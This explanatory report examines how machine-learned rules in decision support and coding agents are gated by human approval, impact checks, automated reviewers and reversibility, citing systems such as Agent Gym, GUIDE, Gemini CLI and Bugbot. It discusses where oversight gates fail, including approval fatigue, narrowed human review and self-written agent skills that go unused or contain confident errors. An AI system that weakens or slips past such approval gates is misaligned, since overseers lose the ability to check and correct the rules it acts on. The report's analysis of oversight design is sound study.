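# Human approval of machine-learned rules and the preference for reversible actions in AI decision support

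## How a detected pattern becomes a rule that affects people

A decision-support system is software that helps someone decide about a case, such as whether to admit a patient, pay an insurance claim or grant a benefit. Experts wrote the rules of the earliest systems by hand. Many later systems derive their rules by searching records of past cases for features that tend to go with a particular outcome. Organisations often require that a person approve a learned rule before it takes effect, and that the system prefer actions people can undo.

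Both constraints also appear in coding agents, which are programs built on large language models that read a software project, change its files and run commands. Many of these agents keep lessons from earlier work and apply them later, so their makers must decide when the agents may apply a lesson from old cases to new ones, as hospitals and insurers already had to do with their own systems.

### From stored cases to an active rule

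A hypothetical insurer covers homes against water damage. A search of its closed claims finds 400 in which the customer bought the policy less than 60 days before the leak and the file contains no plumber's report. Handlers refused 388 of them. This link between the two features and refusal is a detected pattern, which so far only describes past decisions.

A rule adds to the pattern an instruction for handling the next claim with both features. A *candidate rule* is one that the system has drafted from a pattern and that does not yet affect any case. The insurer's draft might be to hold such a claim until a person has looked at it, or to deny it outright. If the 388 claims had ended in payment, the obvious draft would be to pay the next one at once. The count of 388 does not determine whether to hold or deny the claim, so whoever designed the system or edits the draft chooses.

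*Activation* is the moment a candidate rule starts to affect real cases. An *approval gate* is a point at which a rule or an action waits until someone with authority, the *approver*, accepts, edits or rejects it. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that change themselves through experience, distinguishes four moments: observing something, proposing a change, adopting it and reusing it. At the insurer, the pattern might surface in March and the draft rule in April, with activation in June and the first affected claim a day later. A longer gap between proposal and adoption allows wider checks and reduces the risk of acting on thin evidence, but it delays any good the rule would do.

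In the survey's formal version, the gate is a function of the proposed change and three other inputs: a summary of the change's validation results, a record of where it came from and who has authority over it, and the scope in which the system may reuse it. If the function returns 1, the system applies the change; otherwise, nothing changes. The function may consist of automatic tests, a user's approval, an organisation's policy or some mixture, so a gate need not involve a human.

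A learned rule can be checked before it takes effect, afterwards, or each time it is used. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, holds the memories and skills it drafts until the user approves them, as Zhou and colleagues report, whereas Anthropic's Claude Code writes its memory directly and lets the user inspect and edit it afterwards. GitHub Copilot checks a stored fact against the current code before each use. The insurer has much the same options: a manager can approve the draft rule, review it once it is running, or have handlers confirm each decision made under it. Sometimes the person whom a rule will affect is also the one who approves it, though an insurance customer has no such say over the insurer's rules. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works out an investor's preferences through conversation, looks for possible cutoffs and conditions,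 and adds a rule to that investor's set once the investor confirms it.

A rule may still change after activation. Zhou and colleagues describe updates that move from candidate to active and later to revised, quarantined or retired as evidence comes in. Switching a rule off can be easy. In *Agent Gym* (2026), by Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google Cloud, each rule has a flag that lets staff disable it without deleting its history. But retiring a rule affects only future decisions, so claims that the insurer has already refused under it stay refused until someone reopens them.

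Those refusals also go back into the store of closed claims. If the system automatically denies the next 100 matching claims, the records will contain 488 refusals in 500 claims, and the refusal rate will have risen from 97% to 97.6% although nobody has examined any of the new claims. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of loop with the phrase "past events become future causes". The survey found plenty of work on which lessons to accept, but little on repairing what a bad lesson has already influenced.

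### What can be undone

An action is *reversible* if someone with the authority to do so can fully restore the earlier state. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, require an exact inverse, such as deleting a file the agent has just created. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of ticking a box on a form that nobody has submitted.

An action is *compensable* if people can only partly make up for its effects. A traveller who cancels a ticket gets back the fare minus a fee, and a correction sent after a mistaken email does not unsend the email. Waghmare and Sufi point out in *Can You Undo It?* (2026) that a compensable action can still do serious harm before the compensation arrives.

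An action is *irreversible* if nobody can undo or compensate for its effects at acceptable cost. Zhai and colleagues give the examples of a settled financial transaction and the deletion of unique data without a backup. Their scheme resembles the saga, an idea from 1987 database research in which engineers split a long transaction into steps and pair each step with another that would counteract it.

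A long hold on a claim can cause the customer harm that can at best be compensated, even though holding looks like the mildest of the insurer's three options. A handler can release the claim and return the file to its earlier state, but the house may have been damaged in the meantime. Courthouse News reported on a lawsuit against State Farm in which a homeowner, Jacqueline Huskey, said the insurer took two months to send adjusters after a hailstorm and four months to approve the cost of internal repairs. The complaint says leaks from the unrepaired roof damaged a kitchen and two bathrooms. These are allegations, but a leaking roof can plausibly cause such damage when repairs are delayed.

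Paying a claim at once moves the risk to the insurer. If it pays by mistake, it can ask for the money back and will probably recover some of it after sending letters and perhaps hiring lawyers. The payment is therefore compensable if recovery succeeds and irreversible if it fails, with the loss limited to the size of the claim.

Denial is harder to classify. The insurer can reverse it and pay late, but in practice the customer has to appeal first. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers selling plans through HealthCare.gov, the US federal site, denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024. Customers appealed at least 263,000 of these denials, roughly three in a thousand, and the insurers upheld 66% of the denials they reconsidered. The 85 million include duplicates and claims with missing information, and insurers later covered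 some of the services on a fresh claim, so the total is not a count of wrongful denials. Still, so few people appeal that the right to do so reverses very few denials. In an earlier KFF survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to take a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

### Approving a rule and approving an action

Suppose 40 claims a month arrive with both features. A handler who approves one denial has that claim's file open and decides about that customer. A manager who approves the denial rule decides about 480 customers in the first year without having seen any of their claims, most of which have not been filed yet. A mistake by the handler affects one customer, while a mistake by the manager is repeated until someone notices it. But the manager makes a single decision and can spend a day on it, while the handlers would have to make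 480 decisions with care.

Before anyone approves a candidate rule, an *impact check* can show the manager some of those unseen claims by running the rule on stored cases to see which ones it would change. *Agent Gym* includes this check in its procedure. At the invented insurer, the check would find the 12 claims that handlers paid despite both features, and a careful manager would read those first. If eight of them involved a burst water main in the street, the rule would need an exception.

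People can also approve a rule while believing that they are approving a single action. A *standing permission* is one approval that lets all later actions of the same kind proceed without asking again. *Guarded Commits* (2026), a design for approvals in language-model workflows, distinguishes fresh human review from reuse of an earlier decision and from a written automation rule. Its example of a written rule lets documentation changes skip human review only if every changed file is on a fixed list and all the secondary checks pass. Reusing earlier decisions is riskier, because the software may treat two different situations as the same and apply a decision where it does not belong. A claims handler who refuses one claim and ticks a box marked "treat similar claims the same way" has activated a rule, and which later claims it affects depends on what the software counts as similar.

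Chen and colleagues distinguish permission to store a lesson from permission to let it influence later decisions. They treat success in one case as evidence that the lesson is useful, but not as authority to apply it more widely. By that standard, the handler had authority over one claim but exercised it over all the others.

### Why a sound pattern can make a bad rule

The insurer's pattern is statistically solid. With 388 refusals in 400 claims, the 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate is roughly 95% to 98%. More claims of the same kind would narrow the interval, but the rule could still be bad.

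The records show what handlers decided, which may differ from what the policy entitled customers to. The same 388 refusals could have come from handlers who distrusted new customers or from handlers who read every policy correctly. The State Farm lawsuit concerns this kind of bias. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, the plaintiffs allege that a fraud-prediction program was biased against Black homeowners and led to them facing more hurdles than white homeowners. In September 2023 the court allowed a claim of disparate impact to proceed, which means a claim that a practice burdens one group more heavily, whatever its intent. The parties were still gathering evidence in February 2026, so the allegation remains unproven.

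A feature can also be a proxy for something else. A missing plumber's report may mean that the leak was invented, or that the customer could not afford a plumber. The best-known example comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the project's methods, a rule learner, produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they did better than the general population. But using the rule to decide admissions would have been dangerous, because it would have sent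 home patients whom intensive care had kept alive.

The asthma rule would probably have passed an impact check because it was consistent with the stored cases, in which most asthmatic patients had received the care that the rule would withhold. People caught the rule because they could read it and knew enough medicine to find it absurd. The project team then decided not to use its most accurate models, neural networks, on real patients, because nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. This is good evidence that a knowledgeable reader can stop a rule that the data support, but it is only one case, and the error was unusually obvious.

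*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) gives a less reassuring explanation, in which the core problem is a mismatch between what the model estimated and what its users needed to know. The model estimated how patients fare with the usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know who could do without that care. Caruana and colleagues proposed to repair their model by deleting or redrawing the asthma term, and they suspected that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain had misled it in the same way. If the 2023 explanation is right, an approver who removes only the absurd asthma rule leaves the mismatch in place, along with any other rules it has distorted less visibly.

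A rule can also be correct when it is approved and cause harm a year later because conditions have changed. After a hard frost, for example, every plumber in the district may have a three-week waiting list, and a missing report then means nothing. Zhou and colleagues describe a similar problem in software, where a workaround suits one version of a component but becomes wrong when an agent keeps it as an unconditional rule.

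### From advice to action

In decision support in the strict sense, the software recommends and a person decides every case. Organisations tend to give up this human decision gradually, starting with the simplest cases. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that the insurer processed 49.7% of its German pet-insurance claims fully automatically in 2025. When the system is uncertain, it passes the claim to a human expert.

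In Australia, Allianz uses several software agents to settle claims for spoiled food, and the processing time for claims under 500 Australian dollars has fallen from about seven days to less than one. Possible rejections go to experienced claims handlers. Allianz has in effect automated the "pay" version of the invented rule and kept human review for the "deny" version, which fits the fact that a wrong denial costs the customer money and a wrong payment does not. The company gives no error rates, so there is little evidence of how accurate the decisions are.

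Coding agents go further by editing files and running commands as they work, leaving the person only to answer requests for permission, sometimes a great many in a day. The newest measurements of how people give approval come from these agents.

There are four competing positions on how to govern such systems. The first is that a person should approve every learned rule before it is activated. The second is that tests and measured results should decide, with an *automated reviewer*, a model or program that takes the approver's place, handling routine items. The third is that systems should favor actions that people can undo, and the fourth is that a named person must answer for the decision. Supporters of these positions disagree about what share of bad items approvers stop (their *catch rate*); whether anything can prevent *approval fatigue*, the loss of attention that comes from reviewing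 many requests that are nearly all harmless; whether a system can determine in advance what people will be able to undo; and when the benefits of an approval step outweigh its drawbacks.

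## The case for human sign-off on every learned rule

The case for human sign-off starts with the fact that a statistically sound pattern may not make a sensible rule. Tiwari and colleagues write, "Statistical validity does not necessarily imply a rule is plausible within a domain." Their investment system, GUIDE, mines rules from survey data and shows each one to a developer before using it. The asthma rule from the pneumonia project was statistically valid but implausible.

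People who work in a field also know exceptions that are missing from its records. An accounts clerk may know that one contractor never has to send a certain form, because the two firms agreed on it by phone years ago. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues built Agent Gym so that experts could turn this kind of knowledge into rules without going through an engineer. They write that an expert usually describes a mistake informally, an engineer interprets the description and changes the code, and details get lost. In Agent Gym the expert approves the rule directly, and no rule takes effect without that approval.

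Timing also matters. If the insurer's manager rejects the denial rule in April, no customer loses anything to it. A manager who notices the problem in September has to reopen about 120 refused claims, some of them from people who have already paid for repairs or gone without them.

Rejecting a rule is harmless only if current practice is harmless. An invoice system, for example, keeps making the same mistake until somebody approves the correction. Supporters of sign-off can reply that people at least know the faults of the old way, whereas a new rule may fail in ways nobody expects. That is a good reason for caution when a rule takes something away from people, but a weaker one when it removes a known nuisance or danger.

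### Agent Gym: one correction becomes a rule

In Agent Gym, a rule begins with a single case. The demonstration system, which processes invoices, might reject a contractor's invoice for lacking a work authorisation form, even though the contractor's annual agreement makes the form unnecessary. The accounts expert opens the case and types a correction in ordinary language. A language model then uses the comment, the case, the existing rules and a written book of business rules to draft a candidate rule with conditions and an action.

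Program code checks that the draft rule has the right format, then runs its conditions on the contractor's invoice. If they do not match, the model broadens them. The impact check then lists any other matches in a sample of stored cases. If the rule catches invoices that the expert did not have in mind, the model adds conditions, such as the vendor's name, a range of amounts or a type of service. This cycle can run up to three times. If unwanted matches remain, the expert sees the rule with a warning. The expert can accept the rule, reject it or ask for a revision, which goes through the same checks. The model cannot skip these steps because the sequence is in the code, not in the model's instructions.

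The loop's checks establish that a rule has a valid form, catches the case at hand and leaves most or all of a sample of other cases alone. This falls short of the claim by Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues that the loop guarantees a rule's correctness before the expert approves it. None of the checks tests whether the correction is right, so a clerk who misremembers the annual agreement will get a well-formed, narrow and wrong rule. A rule can also become too narrow, because the impact check appears to count every additional match as collateral damage, even when the match is a stored invoice with the same mistake. An expert who sees a clean result should ask whether the rule now fits only one vendor.

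The expert needs to read a rule's action as closely as its conditions. Some rules write a fixed value into a field, so the expert can see exactly what will change. Others have a language model work out the right values or continue a case that the invoice system stopped too early. An expert who approves one of these rules knows when the model will act but not what it will write. The impact check does not help here because it tests only the conditions.

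Before saving an approved rule, the software checks it against the existing ones for duplicate identifiers, clashing priorities and overlapping scope. It also makes a dated backup of the whole rule base. It stores the rule with the approver's name, the date, the cases that prompted the rule and the relevant passage in the book of business rules.

In Agent Gym, the expert who asks for a rule can also approve it. Agent Gym requires approval from several people only for deeper changes, meaning changes to the book of rules or to the invoice system's own logic. For ordinary rules, its designers say that a second approval from an administrator or senior manager may be necessary "in some cases". But an ordinary rule could cause an insurer to refuse hundreds of claims. The number of people a rule affects would be a better basis for requiring a second approver than the part of the system it changes.

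Agent Gym does not yet have review queues, expiry dates or performance tracking for each rule. Its designers plan to flag rules that have matched nothing for a set period. That would miss the water-damage rule after a hard frost, because the rule would match more claims than ever. They also plan to record whether each rule's corrections are right, which is more likely to expose such a rule if somebody keeps checking the results.

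### GUIDE: rules mined from a survey

GUIDE recommends investment portfolios, and it makes its first guess about a new client using rules mined from a US survey of investors. The software groups respondents by age, income or the assets they own, and compares each group's average on some trait with the average for everyone. It drafts a rule only if the group contains at least 5% of respondents and differs by at least 10 points on a 100-point scale. In one example, investors aged 55 and over average 12 points below the overall mean on how far ahead they plan, and 80% of them score below that mean. The resulting rule gives older investors a shorter time horizon, with a confidence of 0.8.

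A language model turns each rule into one English sentence. The developer responsible for the domain then accepts, edits or drops the rule, and the system records the decision. The developer can change every part of a rule, including its direction, threshold, confidence and how strongly it shifts the first guess. The software rejects an edit, and explains why, if the edit names a trait that the system does not have, gives no valid direction, or sets one of the numbers outside the range from 0 to 1. These checks ensure that the software can read the rule, but they do not test whether it still matches the survey. A developer could therefore raise the confidence from 0.8 to 1.0 without any evidence.

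The review step can also show how the approved rules interact. One rule might lower the assumed risk appetite of older investors, while another raises it for people who own cryptocurrency. Each looks reasonable alone, but a 60-year-old with cryptocurrency triggers both. Someone reading the rules one at a time could easily miss the conflict, so the developer can see which groups would trigger which rules before the rules affect any client. Agent Gym also checks for overlaps, but only between a new rule and the existing ones.

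The English sentence is convenient, but a developer who trusts it without checking the underlying fields is approving the language model's paraphrase. The developer also may not know much about how people invest. If the argument for sign-off is that practitioners know the exceptions, an experienced financial adviser would be a more natural choice of reviewer.

### Gemini CLI: drafts wait in an inbox

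Gemini CLI's *Auto Memory*, an experimental feature that is off by default, looks for lessons in a user's past sessions. According to its documentation, a background process starts when the user opens a new session and considers only earlier sessions that have at least 10 user messages and have been inactive for at least three hours. It drafts updates to the agent's memory and reusable instructions called skills, but only when the evidence is strong, so many runs produce nothing.

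The process can write its drafts only to an inbox. It cannot directly edit active memory, settings, credentials or the project's shared instruction file. The user sees a message with the number of waiting drafts and can read each one before applying or discarding it. The user also decides whether a new skill will be available everywhere or just in the current workspace. Drafts the user ignores stay on disk, but the agent does not load them.

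This gate covers only lessons that the software has inferred. If a user tells the agent to remember something, the agent can edit the memory file immediately, which seems reasonable since the user has already decided. The weak part is the impact check. Before showing a change to an existing skill, the software makes a trial run to check that the edit works as a file change, so the user sees the new text but not which future tasks it will affect.

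### Approval in an earlier expert system

Designers of rule-based systems were recording approvals long before language models. Megan Vazey and Debbie Richards proposed one such scheme for a call centre in a paper in the proceedings edited by Kang, Hoffmann and colleagues (2004), *The Pacific Knowledge Acquisition Workshop 2004*. The centre handled about 50 new problems a day locally and 300 worldwide, and many staff would add rules linking problems to solutions. For each problem, the design separated the answers that the current rules produced ("live"), those a user had confirmed ("registered") and those a trusted expert had endorsed ("approved"). Each rule could also carry its approver's name and the date. If a later rule change gave an old case a different answer, staff could send that case back for approval.

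In this design, however, staff could see live answers without waiting for an expert's approval, which only indicated how far to trust an answer. Software that displays "approved" next to a rule may work this way or may withhold answers until an expert approves, so buyers would benefit from asking which it does.

The paper also describes a precursor to the impact check. In the method the paper built on, anyone adding an exception to a rule had to show how the new case differed from the stored cases under that rule. Vazey and Richards expected hundreds or even thousands of cases to accumulate, so they proposed comparing the new case only with those that had a distinct set of features, and possibly only with those less than a year old. This saves work, but a date limit leaves out rare old exceptions, which a newcomer to the job is least likely to know about.

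### What a gate specification contains

Together, these designs suggest what an organisation has to decide before its approval gate is clearly defined. The table shows how three of the designs handle each decision.

| Element | Agent Gym | GUIDE | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Conditions on the fields of a case | A group of investors and a trait | One user or one workspace |
| Evidence | An expert's comment on one case | Survey averages and a confidence figure | Transcripts of past sessions |
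| Impact check | Conditions run on a sample of stored cases | View of which groups trigger which rules | Trial run of edits to existing skills |
| Who may approve | A subject expert, with several people for deeper changes | The developer for the domain | The user |
| Version | Dated backup before each change | Record of rules accepted, edited or dropped | Edits shown against the existing file |
| Expiry | None yet | None described | None described |
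| If nobody answers | The rule stays inactive | The rule stays inactive | The draft stays in the inbox |

For the invented insurer, the scope would be home water-damage claims on policies less than 60 days old with no plumber's report. The scope should also state what the rule may do, for example hold a claim for five working days but never deny it. The evidence would include the 12 paid claims as well as the 388 refusals.

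An impact check is simple when a rule's conditions either match a case or do not, but it is harder when a language model takes part in the decision, because results then vary from one run to the next. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes a support assistant for supercomputer users at Argonne National Laboratory and a second program that works out why the assistant gave a bad answer. When the Argonne team edited the second program's instructions without changing their meaning, 9 of 171 diagnoses changed in one run and 11 in another. An approver who sees that a new rule would alter 10 cases therefore needs to know how many would have changed without it. The team names in advance the cases that a change should improve and the ones it should leave alone. They accepted three of the 12 real changes they tested this way.

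A rule about who may approve changes works best when the system's access rights enforce it. At Argonne, the account that drafts additions to the assistant's documentation cannot merge them, so a designated owner must approve each one. No addition had gone through that step when Jiang and colleagues published.

A version number ties an approval to the exact wording of a rule. If a handler later changes 60 days to 90, the manager's approval should lapse, just as the call-centre design would have sent changed cases back to the expert. An expiry date covers cases where the rule stays the same but conditions change. The insurer might let the water-damage rule lapse after six months unless the manager renews it, or sooner if the waiting time for plumbers exceeds two weeks.

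An approval system also needs to define what a missing response means. The Argonne review software records an unanswered item as uncertain, never as agreement. All three designs in the table keep a rule inactive if nobody responds, which follows from the view that a bad rule is worse than no rule. But if a rule would warn nurses about a dangerous drug combination, keeping it inactive could do more harm than activating it. An organisation could set a deadline after which the draft goes to a second approver, so that one busy person cannot block a useful rule by forgetting it.

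### Clinicians judging machine-suggested changes

Neither Agent Gym nor GUIDE has been tested for how well its approvers judge. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues report only software tests of Agent Gym. Tiwari and colleagues tried GUIDE on five simulated investors, with a language model playing the client, and left studies with people for later. They compared several versions of the system, but none without the developer's review. Adding the mined rules and survey averages to the most basic version barely changed the average shortfall of its first recommendation (0.444 against 0.442), which improved only once the system could also discover new preferences in conversation. The trials therefore provide almost no evidence of what a developer's sign-off contributes.

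Better evidence comes from a hospital study of the alerts that electronic patient record systems show to clinicians, such as a warning against certain painkillers in pregnancy. Clinicians dismiss most of these alerts. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) analysed 2,991,823 alerts that appeared at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in 2019 and 2020, of which staff had accepted 12.3%. The researchers trained models to predict from 2,689 features whether a clinician would accept an alert, then extracted if-then rules describing situations in which acceptance was unlikely. Each rule became a suggestion to suppress an alert in that situation, such as the painkiller warning on the postpartum ward.

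After statistical filtering, 1,727 suggestions remained. The team compared them with the hospital's log of changes to its alerts and found that 76 fully or partly matched changes that staff had made on their own. In interviews, clinicians and other staff identified another 20 as clinically correct. Together, these 96 suggestions would have removed 278,807 alerts, or 9.3% of the total.

The suggestions that clinicians rejected are the strongest evidence for sign-off in this study. One would have stopped showing staff from one behavioural health department an urgent alert about patients with suicidal thoughts. A suggestion passed the filter only if staff had failed to accept more than 98% of the alerts in the situations it covered, so the statistical support was very strong. The clinicians said that the department a colleague logs in from has no bearing on whether the patient needs a safety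 assessment, and they took the pattern as a sign that the staff needed training. They gave a similar answer to a suggestion to stop reminding nurses at one hospital to record children's weights. A committee also kept an alert about offering naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, because of a Tennessee law that the model could not take into account.

The suicide and weight suggestions have the same flaw as the insurer's pattern, because they treat what staff did as what they should do. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* raises the same concern, that machine-learning methods that rely on users' responses to alerts may perpetuate poor clinical decisions.

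Still, the study does not yield a catch rate. Hundreds of the 1,727 suggestions concerned alerts that the hospital had since retired, so the other 1,631 cannot be counted as rejections by clinicians. More fundamentally, Liu and colleagues counted a suggestion as helpful if staff had made the same change or experts agreed with it. Because human judgment was the standard, the study could not also measure how often that judgment was wrong.

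Some of its results also count against relying on people alone. The hospital had an active programme for reviewing alerts, with 28 clinicians taking part in a six-month effort in 2020. Even so, it had made only 62% of the helpful changes by 2021, and human review had missed 22% of them altogether. Waiting for people to make these changes left clinicians dismissing pointless alerts for months or years, which supports having software propose them.

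The researchers studied past records from one medical centre and did not implement the suggestions, so the effects on patients are unknown. They called for a prospective study at several sites, but none seems to have appeared.

An earlier experiment at Vanderbilt shows why an approval gate should let reviewers edit. In *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support*, Liu, Wright and colleagues (2023) asked five clinicians to rate 36 suggestions from ChatGPT and 29 from human experts for improving seven alerts, without telling them which were which. On a scale from 1 to 5, ChatGPT's suggestions averaged 2.7 for usefulness and 1.8 for willingness to accept them without edits, while the experts' averaged 3.5 and 2.8. The study used ChatGPT from early 2023, so the gap is weak evidence about current models. But even the human suggestions mostly needed changes,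 and nine of the 20 best-rated suggestions came from ChatGPT. A reviewer who could only accept or reject would have had to discard many good ideas or let their flaws through.

One of those nine recommended adding three drugs to a list, and one of the three, "etanerfigut", does not exist. The clinicians gave the suggestion 4.4 for usefulness and 2.2 for acceptance without edits. Suggestions without such an error scored about as low on acceptance, so the 2.2 doesn't show that the clinicians spotted the invented drug. A reviewer can correctly judge an idea to be good and still miss a mistake in its wording, which matters when a computer will follow that wording literally as a rule.

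### Rules people write and rules people approve

Supporters of human involvement can also point to *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agent skills. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a certain kind of task, so a skill that an agent writes for later use is a kind of learned rule. The benchmark tested agents on 87 tasks with and without skills that people had prepared. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, these skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. On three of the combinations, agents also attempted the tasks after writing their own skills, and their pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower than with no skills.

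These figures replace those from the benchmark's first version. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, still gives the older figures: a gain of 16.2 points for curated skills and a loss of 1.3 for self-written ones. The newer results look much worse for machine-written rules, but part of the difference is unrelated to the quality of the rules. In 10 of 12 runs that Li and colleagues examined with two of the agents, the agent that was supposed to use the new skills never opened or mentioned them. In another case, writing a skill used up the run before the task was finished.

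Some self-written skills contained confident errors. One stated that a 3D scan used millimetres, and both agents that followed it gave a mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. Ten days later, the benchmark's maintainers changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, so even this example is less clear-cut. *FinSkillBench* (2026), which covers investment tasks, offers a cleaner comparison. Agents loaded their self-written skills in 97.7% of runs (excluding one model), but the skills still rarely improved accuracy.

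Even a clean result of this kind would be evidence about curation, not approval. People wrote the curated skills from their own experience or took them from public collections. The organisers then selected 87 tasks from 400 submissions, using automatic checks and at least half an hour of human review for each submission that passed them. They also dropped tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, which probably inflates the average gain. An approver only reads a machine's draft and decides whether to let it through. Writing a good procedure from scratch requires thinking through the task, which an approver can skip.

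Even the curated skills, which people had written and reviewed, lowered the average pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. Li and colleagues traced the losses they examined to skills that prescribed one "correct" method without saying where it applied or offering a simpler alternative. Experts can approve a procedure like that because it is right in principle, but with a scope field they would at least have to say when to use it.

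A human author is not always necessary either. In *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent repeatedly revised skills after studying where they failed, and a separate automated reviewer accepted or rejected each revision. On 83 of the SkillsBench tasks, the resulting skills had a pass rate of 60.7%, compared with 56.4% for the human-curated ones. The self-written skills in SkillsBench were not tested and revised in this way, so their poor results may reflect a lack of testing more than a lack of human judgment. Measuring what approval itself adds would require comparing machine drafts used as written with the same drafts after an expert has accepted, edited or rejected them, and none of these benchmarks includes that comparison.

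## The case for letting tests and results decide

Anyone who reads a candidate rule has to guess how it will work on future cases. Supporters of the second position would instead let test results and later outcomes decide whether a rule stays active, and ask people only about questions that tests cannot settle, such as whether a state law requires a hospital to keep an alert. They also doubt that asking people more often makes anyone safer. Gomes and McPeak argue in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts.

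*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes how the team behind Anthropic's coding agent applies this view to its own software, about 90% of which the agent now writes. Automatic tests and AI reviewers check every change. A program then estimates the risk and requires approval from two people, one person or nobody, although some parts of the code always need a person's approval. The team tries to minimize the human time spent on review without causing more incidents or having to withdraw more changes after merging them. Wang reasons that skipping review doesn't save time if somebody later has to spend that time repairing the damage.

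Between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would still have reverted 20% more changes in total. The figures also do not separate the effect of less human reading from that of better automatic checks. The team can tolerate mistakes and learn from them because Anthropic's employees try new features first and the team can quickly switch off a faulty one, whereas an insurer cannot try out its refusals on its own staff.

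### Bugbot's learned rules

Bugbot, from the software company Cursor, reviews pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and comments on possible bugs. Zhao explains in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* how developers' responses become rules for later reviews. A developer might downvote a comment or reply that it was wrong, or a human reviewer might point out a bug that Bugbot missed. Bugbot drafts candidate rules from these signals and continues to evaluate them against new pull requests. It activates a candidate once enough signals support it, and it can disable an active rule that starts to draw consistently negative signals. Cursor's release note, *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support*, describes both steps as automatic, though users can edit or delete any rule.

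Bugbot's learning feature is enabled on more than 110,000 code repositories and has generated more than 44,000 rules. If each rule belongs to one repository, roughly 60% or more of the repositories have no learned rule. Either the threshold for drafting a rule is fairly strict or most projects produce few usable signals.

Zhao also reports that developers now fix 78% of the bugs Bugbot points out before they merge the change, up from 52% in July 2025. Zhao attributes the whole rise to earlier experiments by Cursor's own staff, so it isn't evidence for learned rules. Zhao also treats an unfixed bug as a false alarm, but a developer in a hurry may ignore a real one. A rule that hides a type of comment developers tend to ignore will therefore raise the percentage even if the comments are correct. The suggestion to hide suicide alerts at Vanderbilt came from the same kind of reasoning, although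 a missing code comment will usually do less harm.

Some customers want a person to approve learned rules. In a 2026 request on Cursor's forum, *API or Git-based workflow to promote Bugbot learned rules into repository rules*, a user explains that their team keeps its own review rules under version control, where colleagues check every edit. Bugbot's learned rules sit in a separate dashboard and can duplicate or contradict the team's. The user asks for an approval mode that keeps learned rules inactive until a person validates them, and for a link from each rule to the comments that produced it. This is only one request, but it describes a problem that more feedback would not solve, because developers can downvote an unhelpful comment without knowing that the rule behind it conflicts with a policy their team has already agreed on.

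### Rules that keep a record of their results

Bugbot's developers have not published a test comparing learned rules with no rules. *Closing the Feedback Loop* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test in financial forecasting. A language model used a chart of 20 days of share prices to predict which way the price would move over the next five. The system learned rules from 2013 to 2016 data, and the researchers tested it on 2017 data.

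After each batch of about 16 predictions, a second model compared the forecasts made with and without the rules and noted which rules had helped or hurt, given what the market then did. It added these notes to an *evidence log* for each rule, and log entries were never deleted or overwritten. The same model then drafted new rules, retired rules with consistently bad records, and wrote guidance on which rule to follow when two conflicted and when to follow none. A retired rule no longer affected forecasts, but the system kept its wording and log. The system could therefore avoid proposing the same bad rule again, or recognise that a retired rule might be useful once old conditions returned. The insurer could likewise retire its water-damage rule after a hard frost and reconsider it once plumbers have caught up with their work.

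The forecaster got the direction right 51.2% of the time with no rules, but only 46.3% of the time when it used every rule it had accumulated. With evidence logs, rule retirement and guidance, it reached 56.5%. A version that scored its rules and rewrote them in place got 51.1%, no better than having no rules. Cui and colleagues explain that the evidence gathered about a rule no longer applies after a rewrite.

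These results cover five large technology stocks in one test year, 2017, when the market mostly rose. The researchers did not compare their system with a forecaster that predicts a rise every time, which can do well in such a market. They ran each version five times on that same year, so the small spread between runs is little indication of how the system would do in another year. They also tested the logs, the retirement of rules and the guidance together, so it is unclear which of them helped. The study is decent evidence that accumulating rules without managing them can do harm, but no version had a human approver, so it cannot show whether managing rules by their results works better than having people manage them.

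*When Rules Learn* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that comparison. It describes an agent that searches for past Chinese court cases relevant to a dispute, using rules for rewriting the search query, such as adding synonyms for legal terms. For up to 500 steps, the agent wrote new rules, tested combinations of them on 100 queries and dropped the ones that seemed useless. On 700 other queries, the rules developed with the two most successful models found 61.3% and 61.6% of the relevant cases on average, compared with 60.5% for three rules the researchers had written from expert knowledge. With the smallest model, the agent's rules did slightly worse than the human ones. The gain of about one point is small, and the researchers did not get 500 rounds of testing for their own rules. Still, the agent needed no expert to approve its rules in this task, where every test query came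 with a list of correct answers.

### The two-gate validation rule

A new rule can fix the cases that prompted it but break others that used to work. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, work out how much testing is enough to accept such a change. They consider an agent that modifies its own instructions, code and tools while the underlying language model stays the same. Each task gets a score from 0 to 1, and a change is worth adopting if it raises the average score over all the tasks users bring.

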